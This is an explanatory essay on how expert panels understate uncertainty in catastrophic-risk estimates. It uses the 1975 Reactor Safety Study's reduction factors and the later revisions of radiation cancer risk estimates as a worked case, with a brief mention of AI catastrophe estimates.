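# Overconfidence in expert panels' risk estimates for catastrophic technologies

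## What does it mean for an expert panel's uncertainty range to be too narrow?

Governments, regulators and companies often ask panels of experts how likely a technology is to cause a disaster. A panel usually gives a best estimate and a range in which it expects the true value to lie. The range is too narrow when it implies more certainty than the experts have. The best-known case is the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an assessment of nuclear accident risks that an official group reviewed in 1978. The same question now arises about estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe.

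### Why panels estimate and do not simply count

Insurers can estimate the rate of car crashes by counting them, but reactor accidents are too rare for counting to give a precise rate. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2016), Siu, Stutzke and colleagues on the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated the rate from the count alone. US light-water reactors had run for about 3,840 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and had suffered one accident that damaged the core, at Three Mile Island. Given that record, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year, an 80-fold range.

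Counting accidents also requires deciding what to count. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, several analysts divided the number of reactor accidents by the number of reactor-years, and their estimates ranged from one accident per 10,000 reactor-years to one per 500. The highest estimate covered only reactors with Fukushima-type containments and treated the three meltdowns there as independent accidents. Another analyst counted Fukushima once. All of them had to assume, incorrectly, that the plants were alike and did not change over the decades.

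So engineers build models called probabilistic risk assessments, which split an accident into steps, such as a pipe break followed by a pump that fails to start, and combine the likelihoods of the steps. Pump failures are common enough that analysts can estimate their likelihood by counting them. When there are too few data, analysts turn to expert elicitation. Morgan's *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* defines this as seeking carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity, often as probability distributions. The NRC's 2024 *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* recommends it when data are sparse or do not apply, or when an issue is too complex to model accurately.

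### The terms, with one example

Suppose a panel puts the rate of core damage at a plant at 1 in 10,000 a year, with an error factor of 5. The Central estimate here is a median, meaning the panel thinks the true rate is equally likely to be higher or lower. Dividing and multiplying it by 5 gives the uncertainty range, from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 2,000 a year, so the top of the range is 25 times the bottom. The ends of such a range are usually the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the panel is claiming a 90% chance that the true rate lies between them.

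The range describes uncertainty about the accident rate, not about when an accident will happen. Someone who knew for certain that the rate was 1 in 10,000 still wouldn't know whether an accident would happen next year. Risk analysts call the randomness of when accidents happen "aleatory" uncertainty and the lack of knowledge about the rate "epistemic" uncertainty. Only epistemic uncertainty affects the range's width.

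A panel's hit rate is the share of its ranges that contain the true value. The panel is well calibrated if its hit rate matches its stated confidence. *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the usual rule that experts are overconfident if more than 10% of true values fall outside their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges, and underconfident if too few do.

Under this rule, a panel can be overconfident whether it understates or overstates the danger. The panel in the example understated the danger if the plant's true rate is 1 in 500 and overstated it if the rate is 1 in 200,000, and in both cases its range missed by a factor of four. Siu and colleagues report overestimates in early reactor studies, which relied on expert judgment for how often accident-triggering events occur and used higher rates than later statistics supported.

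The width of the range also affects the risk figure itself. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, says that experts asked for 5th and 95th percentiles tend to give values nearer the 25th and 75th, especially for rare events. It offers no data for this, so the claim is best read as a rule of thumb from practitioners at NASA. If the rule holds in the example, the range from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 2,000 contains only half the probability. On the skewed (lognormal) curve that analysts normally use for such rates, a true 90% range would then have an error factor of about 50 and run from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 200. The median would not change, but the mean would rise from about 1 in 6,200 to about 1 in 580, because the long upper tail adds far more than the lower tail takes away. The NRC compares mean values with its safety guidelines,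 so a range that is too narrow can make a plant look roughly ten times safer than it would with the same median and a correct range.

### One expert's doubt, disagreement between experts, and shared error

People use "the uncertainty" to mean the range that a single expert gives, the spread of answers across a panel, or the chance that the whole panel has made the same mistake.

If five experts give central estimates between 1 in 12,000 and 1 in 8,000, each with an error factor of 5, then each expert's uncertainty range is 25-fold. Reporting only the spread of their central estimates as the panel's uncertainty shrinks that range to 1.5-fold. Individual ranges can also be narrower than the disagreement between experts. If one expert says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 100,000, each with an error factor of 3, their ranges do not overlap. At least one of the ranges must be wrong, but this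 can't be seen from either range alone.

Morgan generally prefers to show experts' differing answers side by side rather than merge them, because combining answers based on different theories can produce a curve that matches no expert's view. The aim under the NRC's guidance is to represent the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views. Both approaches depend on who sits on the panel, and neither helps if the whole community is mistaken.

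For that problem Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a simple formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the experts' argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if its own argument A is sound. For example, a report might put the risk at one in a billion. If its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe in that case is one in a thousand, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. That allowance for error seems reasonable, given an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.

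The same flaw barely changes an estimate of 1 in 10,000. Doubling that estimate would take something larger, such as a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and a 1% yearly risk if it is. Ord and colleagues concede that doubt about an argument can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. In their cases it raises the estimate, because the starting figure is so close to zero that nearly any alternative is higher.

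### Doubt about the numbers and doubt about the model

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values that go into a model, such as how often a certain pump fails to start. Model uncertainty is doubt about the model's structure, such as whether cooling the core takes one pump or two, or how the seals on a coolant pump behave once they overheat. In its guidance on uncertainty in risk assessments, the NRC adds completeness uncertainty, which comes from risks that analysts leave out of the model, knowingly or not. The NRC acknowledges that the line between parameter and model uncertainty is not sharp.

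Analysts treat uncertain parameters and uncertain models differently. They give each parameter a probability distribution and carry all the distributions through the calculation, which produces a range for the final result. When they doubt a model, they typically pick one version, then repeat the calculation with another to see how much the result changes. They seldom include the second result in the range. Siu and colleagues state that published ranges for core damage usually reflect only parameter uncertainty.

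An uncertainty range for a reactor's risk can be calculated correctly and still be far too narrow. Reactor studies concentrated on plants at full power until a French study around 1990 found that the risk at low power or during shutdown could be comparable under some conditions. More careful estimates of pump failure rates would not have brought that risk into the earlier ranges. Ord and colleagues think even the distinction between parameter and model uncertainty is too crude, because it leaves out failures of background theory and simple mistakes. In 1999, for example, NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

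### What can show that a range was too narrow

A single accident can seldom show that a panel's range was too narrow. The table gives the chance of different outcomes for 100 identical reactors that each run for 20 years, or 2,000 reactor-years in total, assuming accidents are independent. It covers true rates at the bottom, middle and top of the example range, and far above it.

| True rate per reactor-year | No accident | At least one | Three or more |
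|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 96% | 4% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 37% | 63% | 8% |
| 1 in 200 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | 99.7% |

A single accident makes the upper part of the panel's range more likely but doesn't rule out any of it. Twenty years without an accident are also weak evidence, since they would be unsurprising even at a rate of 1 in 2,000. Three independent accidents would be serious evidence against the panel's range. If an accident follows a path that the model lacks, engineers also learn that the model's structure was incomplete, whatever the accident rate.

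Many comparable ranges test calibration much better than one does. If a well-calibrated expert gives twenty 90% ranges, about two should miss the true value, and the chance that eight or more miss is about 1 in 2,400. That figure assumes that the misses are independent. Twenty estimates from one faulty model tend to miss together, so they are closer to one test than to twenty.

Later measurement can settle whether the range for a single quantity was too narrow. Morgan gives the example of the speed of light. For more than two decades, physicists recommended ranges that did not include the value better instruments later gave, although the physicists had presumably tried to allow for hidden errors in their equipment.

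Operating experience is a good test of the parts of a reactor risk model but a poor test of its total risk estimate. The models' record on the parts is fairly good: Siu and colleagues at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describe general agreement between the component failure rates in risk studies and those that plants later recorded. Recent model estimates of total risk for US plants average about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, which is well within the very wide range that the US record allows. But when the same NRC staff used six core-damage accidents worldwide, they calculated a range from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 1,400, entirely above the average of the US model estimates. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, reports that studies of operating experience almost universally find that risk models dramatically underestimate accidents.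 The NRC staff reply that a count that includes Chernobyl is weak evidence about a present-day American plant. This is a reasonable objection, but they were also answering criticism of their own agency's methods, and they grant that a gap this large should prompt modellers to re-examine their practice.

### Events that can happen only once

All these tests assume a true value that more evidence would gradually reveal. That is roughly the case for a core-damage rate, but not for the probability of human extinction by 2100, which is the kind of estimate that surveys of AI researchers ask for. If a panel puts that probability at 2% to 10%, no later observation will show that the right figure was 6%, whether or not extinction happens, so the range has no hit rate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) plays down the contrast with engineering, on the grounds that the engineers who warned against launching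 the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on either. This is a fair defence of using such probabilities, but it does not provide a way to score them.

The hunt for Osama bin Laden shows, on a smaller scale, why probability estimates are hard to check. In 2011 President Obama's advisers put the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, between 30% and 95%. He was there, but that didn't prove any of their estimates wrong. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that for an immediate decision such a range always reduces to one number. If two urns hold 40% and 80% red marbles and you must draw from one without knowing which is which, your chance of red is 60%.

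A range can still convey how well founded that number is. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and how much the estimate would change with new information. Each gives "too narrow" a usable meaning for a one-off event.

A range is too narrow if it leaves out views that informed specialists hold. In an October 2005 survey, most public health experts estimated around a 10% chance that bird flu would begin to spread efficiently between people within three years, but a minority gave higher estimates. A range drawn tightly around 10% would have left out those higher estimates, whether or not they were right.

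A panel's uncertainty range is also too narrow if its estimate later moves more than the panel led people to expect. For example, a panel might estimate a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and add that, after a year of new research, its estimate should still be between 3% and 8%. People can check that prediction after a year, and if the panel makes many such predictions, they can measure how often its later estimates fall within the predicted ranges.

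An estimate's reliability is harder to score. In 2007 the director of the CIA told President Bush that a Syrian reactor was surely part of a weapons programme, but gave the judgment "low confidence" because his analysts could find no other parts of the programme. Their conclusion rested mostly on what they already believed about Syria. If a panel's estimate of extinction risk also rests mostly on prior beliefs, a narrow range mainly shows that its members started from similar assumptions.

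Lastly, one can check how the same experts do on questions whose answers become known. If their 90% ranges for next year's events contain the true value only 60% of the time, there is reason to suspect that their ranges for the century are also too narrow. A good record on short-term questions is weaker evidence that the century ranges are wide enough. Morgan cautions that people can know a great deal about a subject and still have little basis for prediction, particularly where the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave.

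## How did reduction factors shape the reactor study's cancer estimates, and what did later evidence show?

The Reactor Safety Study estimated how often a reactor would release radioactive material and how many people each release would kill. Some victims would die within weeks of receiving very high doses. Others would develop fatal cancers years or decades later, and the study relied on an advisory group of physicians, physiologists and geneticists to estimate how many. Researchers can check these cancer estimates against later evidence far better than they can check the accident probabilities, because they have kept following the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whose cancers supplied most of the original data.

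### From a dose to a number of deaths

A radiation dose measures the energy that radiation deposits in the body, weighted for how harmful that kind of radiation is. The study gave doses in rem, but scientists now use the gray (Gy) and the sievert (Sv). For gamma rays, which would deliver most of the dose after a reactor accident, 1 gray equals 1 sievert, or 100 rem. The dose rate is how fast a person receives the dose. A person can receive 10 rem in a second from a bomb or over many years from contaminated ground.

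The simplest dose-response model is linear, R = aD, where R is the risk, D is the dose and a is a constant. Every extra rem adds the same risk, so the predicted number of cancer deaths depends only on the total dose to the population. If ten thousand people receive 100 rem each, or ten million receive 0.1 rem each, the total is a million person-rem, and the model predicts the same number of cancer deaths in both groups.

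A linear-quadratic model adds a second term, giving R = aD + bD². The linear term is usually interpreted as damage from a single radiation track, and the squared term as damage from two tracks that hit close together before the cell has repaired the first hit. The squared term shrinks to almost nothing at low doses, and it also shrinks at low dose rates because the cell has time for repairs.

If this curve is right, a straight line drawn from high-dose data overstates the risk of low doses. The line has a slope of a + bD, where D is the high dose, but the true slope near zero is a. Multiplying the line's estimate by a reduction factor of a / (a + bD) corrects for this. The factor is 0.5 if the linear and squared terms contribute equally at the high dose, and 0.2 if the squared term contributes four times as much as the linear one. Radiation scientists now usually quote the inverse, a divisor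 called the dose and dose-rate effectiveness factor, so their "factor of 2" means a multiplier of 0.5.

The correction mattered a great deal in 1975 because the doses in the data were so different from those the study had to assess. The bomb survivors had received between 10 and more than 300 rem almost instantly. In the accidents the study modelled, over 95% of exposed people would receive less than 10 rem to the bone marrow, nearly all of it at less than 1 rem a day.

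### How the study cut the 1972 estimates

The advisers started from a 1972 report by the National Academy of Sciences committee on the Biological Effects of Ionising Radiation (BEIR), the first in a series now known by those initials. The committee had used the linear model and did not reduce its estimates for low doses or doses received slowly.

The study's health appendix, the NRC's *Calculation of Reactor Accident Consequences* (1975), gives three estimates based on those figures. For the upper estimate, the advisers made four small changes to the BEIR numbers and applied no reduction factor. This gave about 122 cancer deaths per million person-rem, excluding thyroid cancer. Leukaemia, breast cancer and lung cancer made up the largest shares. For the lower estimate, the advisers assumed that doses below a threshold of 10 or 25 rem cause no cancer.

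The reactor study's central estimate was its upper estimate multiplied by reduction factors. The factor was 0.2 for anyone who received less than 10 rem in total or less than 1 rem a day, 0.4 for intermediate doses, and 1.0 for people who received more than 25 rem at more than 10 rem a day. The study did not reduce its estimate for breast cancer, because the evidence showed no fall in risk when doctors had split a dose into many parts.

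For a slow, low dose to the whole body, the factor of 0.2 reduces the estimate for cancers other than breast cancer from 96 deaths per million person-rem to about 19. Breast cancer is the only exception to the factor and stays at 26 deaths, so the central estimate is about 45. This is a little over a third of the unreduced total, and breast cancer accounts for more than half of the 45 deaths.

The advisers had grounds for the cut. Both the BEIR committee and a United Nations committee had warned that the linear model probably overstated the risk of low doses and that the true risk might be zero. Animal experiments also suggested that the model overstated this risk. In 1975 the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, an American advisory body, went further and called the BEIR figures of marginal value, if any, for realistic comparisons of risk and benefit. According to the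 NRC, the advisers unanimously believed that even their reduced central estimates were probably too high.

The upper estimate was less cautious than it looks. It included uncertainty about whether slow doses are less harmful than fast ones, but almost none about the underlying risk per rem. For people who received large, fast doses, the reduction factor was 1.0, so the upper estimate was no higher than the central one.

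The 1972 committee had published a much wider range. It estimated that exposing the whole US population to 0.17 rem a year would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year. The low and high ends came from two different models of how radiation cancers develop over a lifetime. The study's staff judged the model behind the low end more suitable for reactor accidents and dropped the other, so they based their upper estimate on the bottom of the committee's range.

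### The separate factor for iodine-131

Iodine-131 is among the most plentiful radioactive substances in a reactor release, and the thyroid gland concentrates it. The study's staff assumed that a rem from iodine-131 causes one tenth as many thyroid nodules and cancers as a rem from X-rays.

They regarded this as cautious because it was the highest factor the data suggested. Clinical data on humans suggested factors of about 1/50 for nodules and less for cancers, while animal experiments suggested 1/10 to 1/20. They also acknowledged that the human data on iodine-131 were very limited and recommended more research.

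The factor's weak point was that those clinical data had another possible explanation. Iodine-131 treatment can deliver a dose large enough to destroy the thyroid, and a destroyed thyroid grows no tumours. A low tumour count in treated patients would then be weak evidence about the smaller doses that people downwind of a reactor would receive. In 1978 the study's official reviewers pointed out that the paper cited in support of the factor offered this explanation itself, and they called for a further review.

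### What the 1978 reviewers asked

The NRC had commissioned that review from a group chaired by the physicist H. W. Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) described themselves as non-biologists. They asked how well the study's health estimates represented the consensus of experts, and whether the uncertainties covered "the spectrum of genuinely respectable differences of opinion". They did not try to work out the right number. An outside group can answer the questions they asked by talking to specialists, without waiting decades for more cancers to appear.

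The reviewers judged the study's treatment of early deaths fairly favourably. The key quantity is the dose that kills half the people exposed within 60 days, which the study put at 510 rads (for gamma rays, the same as rem) for people who get good supportive care. Specialists the reviewers consulted gave values from about 400 rads, which would roughly double the number of early deaths, to about 600, which would roughly halve it. The reviewers thought 510 as reasonable as any other figure, but were less comfortable with the assumption about care. With only minimal treatment, about three times as many people would die, and nobody had shown that the country could treat so many casualties at once or had planned properly for it.

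The reactor study's cancer estimates did not cover the full range of expert opinion. Lewis and colleagues found that most radiobiologists supported some reduction factor but disagreed about its size and when to apply it. Some thought a factor of 1.0, meaning no reduction, best fit the evidence, and a very few argued for factors above 1.0 at low doses. The reactor study's upper estimate covered the "no reduction" view but not the disagreement about how radiation cancers build up with age.

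Lewis and colleagues blamed the make-up of the study team. They said its members had worked honestly, but "the spectrum represented by that team was not broad enough", and this narrowed the stated uncertainty. For cancer at low dose rates, they proposed an upper limit of about 5 times the study's values, and certainly no more than 10 times, to cover most of the scholarly disagreement. They also remarked that scientists understood radiation injury far better than almost any comparable harm from chemicals.

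### Absolute and relative risk

The disagreement about age was over two simple models. In an absolute-risk model, a dose adds a fixed number of cancers a year, regardless of people's ordinary risk. In a relative-risk model, the dose raises the ordinary risk by a fixed percentage.

Suppose that 50 in 100,000 people die of cancer each year at age 40 and 1,000 in 100,000 at age 75, and that some dose of radiation adds 5 deaths per 100,000 at age 40. Under an absolute risk model, the dose also adds 5 deaths per 100,000 at age 75. Under a relative risk model, the dose raises the death rate by 10% at both ages, which adds 100 deaths per 100,000 at age 75, twenty times as many as under the absolute model.

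The estimates also depend on how long the extra risk lasts. The study's staff assumed that it ended after a "plateau" of up to 30 years, but some specialists thought it lasted for life. The choice makes little difference within the absolute-risk model. In a later NRC guide to reactor risk analysis, assuming lifetime risk raises the expected deaths only from about 122 to about 147 per million person-rem. Lewis and colleagues calculated that switching to relative risk would multiply the study's estimates by about 1.5 if the 30-year limit were kept. If the extra risk lasted for life, the factor would be about 4, because the percentage increase would also apply in old age, when cancer is common.

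The data available in 1975 were not enough to choose between the models. Only 30 years had passed since the bombings, and survivors who had been children in 1945 were still too young for most cancers. The excess of leukaemia, and possibly of bone cancer, seemed to fade after about 30 years, as the study assumed, but for many other cancers the excess showed no sign of falling and perhaps grew with age. Without saying which model was right, Lewis and colleagues objected that the study's description of the uncertainty was incomplete because it ignored the possibility that relative risk fit some cancers better.

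### Cancer deaths per unit of dose, 1972 to 2006

The later BEIR reports show how estimates of cancer risk changed. Fabrikant (1991), who had served on the 1990 committee, put the first decades of estimates into common units in *The Carcinogenic Risks of Low-LET and High-LET Ionizing Radiations*. His unit is deaths among 10,000 people who each receive 1 gray of gamma rays, which is the same as deaths per million person-rem. A value of 100 means a 1% lifetime risk of fatal cancer per sievert.

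| Source | Absolute risk, no reduction | Relative risk, no reduction | Reduction factor for slow, low doses | Estimate for slow, low doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEIR, 1972 | 120 | 620 | none | 120 to 620 |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | 122 (upper estimate) | not used | 0.2, except breast | 45 (central estimate) |
| BEIR, 1980 | 180 | 500 | about 0.44 | 80 to 230 |
| BEIR, 1990 | rejected | 790 | 0.5 or lower, except leukaemia | at most about 440 |
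| BEIR, 2006 | – | about 825, from a blend of models | 0.67, except leukaemia | about 570 |

The table treats the lower end of each 1980 range that Fabrikant lists, 80 to 180 and 230 to 500, as the reduced value, because the upper end is a little over twice the lower, which matches the divisor of 2.25 that he reports the 1980 committee using. The 1990 committee left readers to apply the reduction for cancers other than leukaemia, suggesting a divisor of 2 or more. Its leukaemia model was linear-quadratic and already included a reduction. The 2006 committee estimated 480 deaths among 100,000 men who each receive 0.1 gray, and 660 among as many women. The average is 570, and undoing the committee's divisor of 1.5, which applied to solid tumours, raises it to about 825.

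The figures are not perfectly comparable, because each committee applied its model to a population with its own age distribution and baseline cancer rates, and the 1975 figures leave out thyroid cancer. These differences are small compared with the changes in the table.

Published accounts give ratios that seem to conflict. The NRC's guide put the 1980 estimates at about half those of 1972, and Fabrikant put the 1990 estimates at three to four times those of 1980. Together, these ratios imply that the 1990 estimates were 1.5 to 2 times those of 1972, yet the 1990 value is more than six times the study's unreduced figure of 122.

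These ratios are all correct, but they compare different things. The 1980 estimates were half those of 1972 because they included a reduction and the 1972 estimates did not. The 1990 estimates were three to four times those of 1980 partly because they left the reduction out. Without the reduction in either year, the relative-risk estimate rose by a factor of only 1.6, from 500 in 1980 to 790 in 1990. The gap between 122 and 790 is large mostly because 122 is an absolute-risk estimate and 790 is a relative-risk estimate.

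The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations underlie most countries' dose limits, made a similar revision, which Wakeford and Laurier (2025) trace in *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors*. In 1977 the ICRP put the risk of fatal cancer at about 1% per sievert. In 1990 it put the risk from low-level exposure at about 5% per sievert and described this as a three- to fourfold increase, although the rounded figures differ by a factor of five. It then lowered the annual dose limits to 20 millisieverts for workers and 1 for the public, where they remain.

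### Did the later values fall inside the 1975 range?

Most later estimates were above the study's range for low doses received slowly, which ran from nearly zero to 122, with a central estimate of 45. Of the 1980 estimates, 80 was within the range and 230 was above it. The 1990 value, after a reduction of one half, was about 440, nearly 10 times the study's central estimate and more than 3 times its upper one. The 2006 value of 570 is about 13 times the central estimate and nearly 5 times the upper one.

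The 2006 committee's 95% intervals for deaths from solid cancers began at 200 for men and 300 for women. Even these low ends are above the study's upper estimate for all cancers.

The reduction factor was only part of the error. Even if the advisers' factor of 0.2 had been right, applying it to the solid cancers in the 1990 estimate gives a total of about 230 deaths per million person-rem, nearly twice the study's upper estimate. The range failed because it excluded the lifetime relative-risk model, which the advisers had seen in the 1972 report and set aside.

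The reviewers' limit held up much better against later estimates. If Lewis and colleagues meant multiples of the central estimate, their "about 5" corresponds to roughly 225 deaths per million person-rem and their "no more than 10" to roughly 450. The 1980 values are then at or below 225, the 1990 value is just under 450, and the 2006 value is somewhat above 450. If they meant multiples of the upper estimate, the limits are about 610 and 1,220, and every later value in the table for slow, low doses falls within these limits. The first reading fits their wording better, because they were discussing low dose rates, where the central estimate applied the reduction. It also fits the arithmetic, since removing the study's reduction multiplies its central estimate by 2.7 and using lifetime relative risk multiplies the result by about 4, for a total factor of about 11.

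A group with no biologists, which mostly asked who disagreed and by how much, came far closer to the later values than the specialists had. But its limit described the opinions held in 1978 and was never meant as part of a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value. On the stricter reading, even that limit was slightly too low.

The NRC replaced the study's health model. According to Evans, Moeller and Cooper (1985), in *Health Effects Model for Nuclear Power Plant Accident Consequence Analysis*, the new project's organisers asked more than 300 scientists to nominate advisers and assembled a group of fifteen. For a fast dose of 1 gray, Fabrikant's table gives the new model's estimates as 290 deaths per million person-rem under absolute risk and 520 under relative risk. The 1975 study's central and upper estimates for such a dose were both 122.

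In 1988 the United Nations committee put the lifetime risk from fast exposure at 4% to 11% per sievert, or 400 to 1,100 in the table's units. Both unreduced values that BEIR committees have published since, 790 and about 825, fall well inside that range. The UN committee had reported results from both the absolute-risk and the relative-risk models.

### Why the estimates rose

One can go from the study's central estimate to the 2006 value in steps and see how much each adds.

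| Step | Deaths per million person-rem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Study's central estimate for slow, low doses | 45 | |
| Remove the study's reduction factors | 122 | × 2.7 |
| Use the 1972 committee's lifetime relative-risk model | 620 | × 5.1 |
| Add later follow-up, revised bomb doses and new methods | 825 | × 1.3 |
| Apply the 2006 committee's reduction | 570 | × 0.7 |

The share assigned to each cause depends on the order of the steps, but the choice of risk model was the largest cause. The alternative model had been in print since 1972. Data collected after 1975 added about a third to the relative-risk figure.

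The new data were the basis for choosing between the models. Fabrikant reports that the estimated number of excess cancer deaths among the survivors nearly doubled, from about 135 by 1975 to about 260 by 1985. As the survivors aged, extra cancers increased roughly in step with ordinary cancer rates, as the relative risk model predicts. The 1990 committee concluded that a constant absolute risk was no longer tenable. It preferred models in which the percentage increase varied with age at exposure and time since exposure, rather than a simple relative risk model.

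Longer follow-up also brings the two models' estimates closer together, because less of the future risk has to be projected. The relative-risk estimate was five times the absolute-risk estimate in the 1972 report, but only about twice as high by 1988.

The revised bomb doses were a separate cause. In 1986 physicists recalculated each survivor's dose and found that neutrons, which do more damage per unit of dose than gamma rays, had contributed much less than they had thought. The same number of cancers was therefore attributed to a smaller effective dose. Fabrikant puts the resulting increase in risk per unit of dose at 40% to 70% for solid tumours and more for leukaemia. That is larger than the whole increase in the table's third step, so other changes in method must have partly offset it. Another dose revision in 2002 made little difference to the cancer estimates.

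Later committees also reduced their estimates by less. The factor for most cancers was 0.2 in the 1975 study, about 0.44 in the 1980 BEIR report, 0.5 or lower in 1990 and 0.67 in 2006. The 1980 committee openly disagreed over which dose-response model to use.

### The present dispute over slow doses

The factor is still in dispute, and the ICRP is reviewing whether to keep it and at what value. Under current ICRP recommendations, described in *Radiation dose rate effects* (2022), regulators halve the solid cancer risk estimated from atomic bomb survivors when a dose is below 100 milligray or arrives at less than about 5 milligray an hour. They make no separate cut for leukaemia because its dose-response model already curves. *On the choice of methodology for evaluating dose-rate effects* (2021) separates the two adjustments that the single factor combines, one for low doses and one for slow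 exposure.

Studies of nuclear workers provide the most direct evidence against a large reduction, because workers receive small doses over whole careers. *Is cancer risk of radiation workers larger than expected?* (2009) compared the risk in 12 studies of people exposed at low dose rates with the risk among atomic bomb survivors. The risk per unit of dose should have been half the survivors' risk if the ICRP's factor was right, or two thirds if the 2006 BEIR factor was. In 11 of the 12 studies, the best estimate was higher than both. Most of the studies were individually too small to rule out either factor, and the combined result was compatible with the BEIR factor and only borderline evidence against the ICRP's.

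A much larger project now pools workers from France, Britain and the United States. *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* (2024) reports the project's main result, a 52% increase in the death rate from solid cancers per gray, with a 90% interval of 27% to 77%. For the bomb survivors up to 1985, Fabrikant gives a 41% increase at 1 gray for all cancers except leukaemia. If slow doses carried half the risk, the workers' figure should be near 20%, and with the 1975 factor of 0.2 it should be near 8%, both below the interval.

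The comparison is rough, because the survivors included women and children and the workers were mostly adult men. But the percentage increase was smaller in male survivors than in female ones, so a closer match on sex would probably widen the gap. For leukaemia, by contrast, the workers' rate rose by 268% per gray, about half the survivors' increase of 521% at 1 gray, as one would expect from a curved dose response.

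Defenders of a reduction reply that smoking, errors in old dose records and the selection of healthy people into nuclear work could distort a small effect. Few biologists expect a dose of radiation to do more harm when it is spread over time, so a higher risk estimate for workers than for bomb survivors could itself be a sign of bias. The results also differ between groups of workers.

On that last point, *Worker studies and their interpretation* (2025) argues that there is no reason to expect the same association in every group, and that a difference does not by itself show bias. The workers' increase is still 46% per gray when lung cancer is left out, so smoking is unlikely to explain most of the effect, though this doesn't address the other possible errors.

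Data on the survivors offer some support for a reduction. Wakeford and Laurier describe recent analyses in which the dose-response curve bends upward for cancer cases in men and for cancer deaths in women, as a linear-quadratic model predicts, but is straight for cancer cases in women. They attribute this mixed pattern to different cancers having curves of different shapes. If so, no single reduction factor can be right for all cancers. They also report a detectable excess of solid cancer among survivors who received less than 100 milligray.

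Animal experiments were the original basis for the reduction and still support one. Fabrikant reports that the 1990 committee saw experimental evidence for divisors of about 3 to 5, equivalent to multipliers of 0.2 to 0.33, and chose a smaller divisor for humans. In *Radiation cancer risk at different dose rates*, Tanooka (2021) proposes a much larger divisor of 14, a multiplier of about 0.07, for everyday environmental dose rates. His method relies on the highest dose at which a study finds no statistically significant increase in tumours. This is a weakness because a small study can miss a real increase and make a harmful dose look safe.

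By contrast, Haley, Paunesku and colleagues (2015) concluded in *The Increase in Animal Mortality Risk following Exposure to Sparsely Ionizing Radiation* that deaths in irradiated animals do not follow a linear-quadratic curve, which the 2006 BEIR committee had used to derive its divisor of 1.5. German officials who assess whether radiation caused a worker's cancer have in effect stopped assuming a reduction. Their software, described in *ProZES* (2020), uses a distribution centred on a factor of 1, on the grounds that studies of slow exposure show no lower risk per unit of dose.

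Kocher, Apostoaei and colleagues (2018), in *Probability Distribution of Dose and Dose-Rate Effectiveness Factor*, tried to express the disagreement as a range. They combined estimates of curvature from the bomb survivors with comparisons between survivors and people exposed slowly. They weighted each estimate by how relevant they judged it to be, and another group could choose different weights. Their divisor for solid cancers has a median of 1.3 and a 90% range of 0.47 to 3.6. This means a slow dose carries about 0.77 times the risk of a fast one, with a 90% range of 0.28 to 2.1.

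The study's main factor of 0.2 was too low compared with that range, but the study's own range for the factor was wide enough to include 0.77. Its lower estimate assumed that small doses do no harm (a factor of 0), and its upper estimate assumed no reduction (a factor of 1). The advisers were reasonably candid about the reduction factor but overconfident about the risk model it multiplied.

A range can allow for both doubts. In a 1999 analysis, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assigned a probability distribution to each assumption in its cancer model and combined them by simulation. The 90% range for whole-body radiation ran from about a third to about twice the central estimate, and the range for the lung ran from a fifth to twice. These ranges are still fairly narrow on the upper side.

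### Inherited damage

While the cancer estimates rose, estimates of inherited damage fell. In 1975 the two looked about equally important. Adding up the study's figures gives between 53 and 124 inherited disorders per million person-rem over all later generations, compared with 45 cancer deaths for low doses received slowly. For inherited damage, the study's staff kept the BEIR committee's tenfold range of uncertainty about how much common disorders with several genetic causes depend on new mutations.

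The ICRP lowered its allowance for inherited harm from 1.3% per sievert in its 1990 recommendations to 0.2% in those of 2007, partly because it now counted only the first two generations instead of all future ones. In the table's units, 0.2% is 20 cases per million person-rem. The study estimated 22 to 36 for the first 60 years after an accident, or roughly two generations, so on that narrower basis the 1975 estimate was only a little high.

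The main human evidence on inherited effects comes from the bomb survivors' children. Wakeford and Laurier report that researchers followed about 58,600 children with at least one parent who had been in one of the two cities during the bombings, and by the end of 2009 had found no discernible effect of the parents' doses on death rates. A recent reanalysis of early pregnancy data found more deaths in the first two weeks of life where the parents' combined dose was higher, but poverty was also greater near the centres of the explosions. The geneticist Hermann Muller had argued as early as 1950 that the survivors' children were unlikely to show a detectable effect even if radiation did cause mutations. Their health is therefore evidence against a large inherited effect, but it does not show that there is none, and the ICRP still bases its estimate mainly on animal experiments.

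## Does agreement within a panel show that the uncertainty is small?

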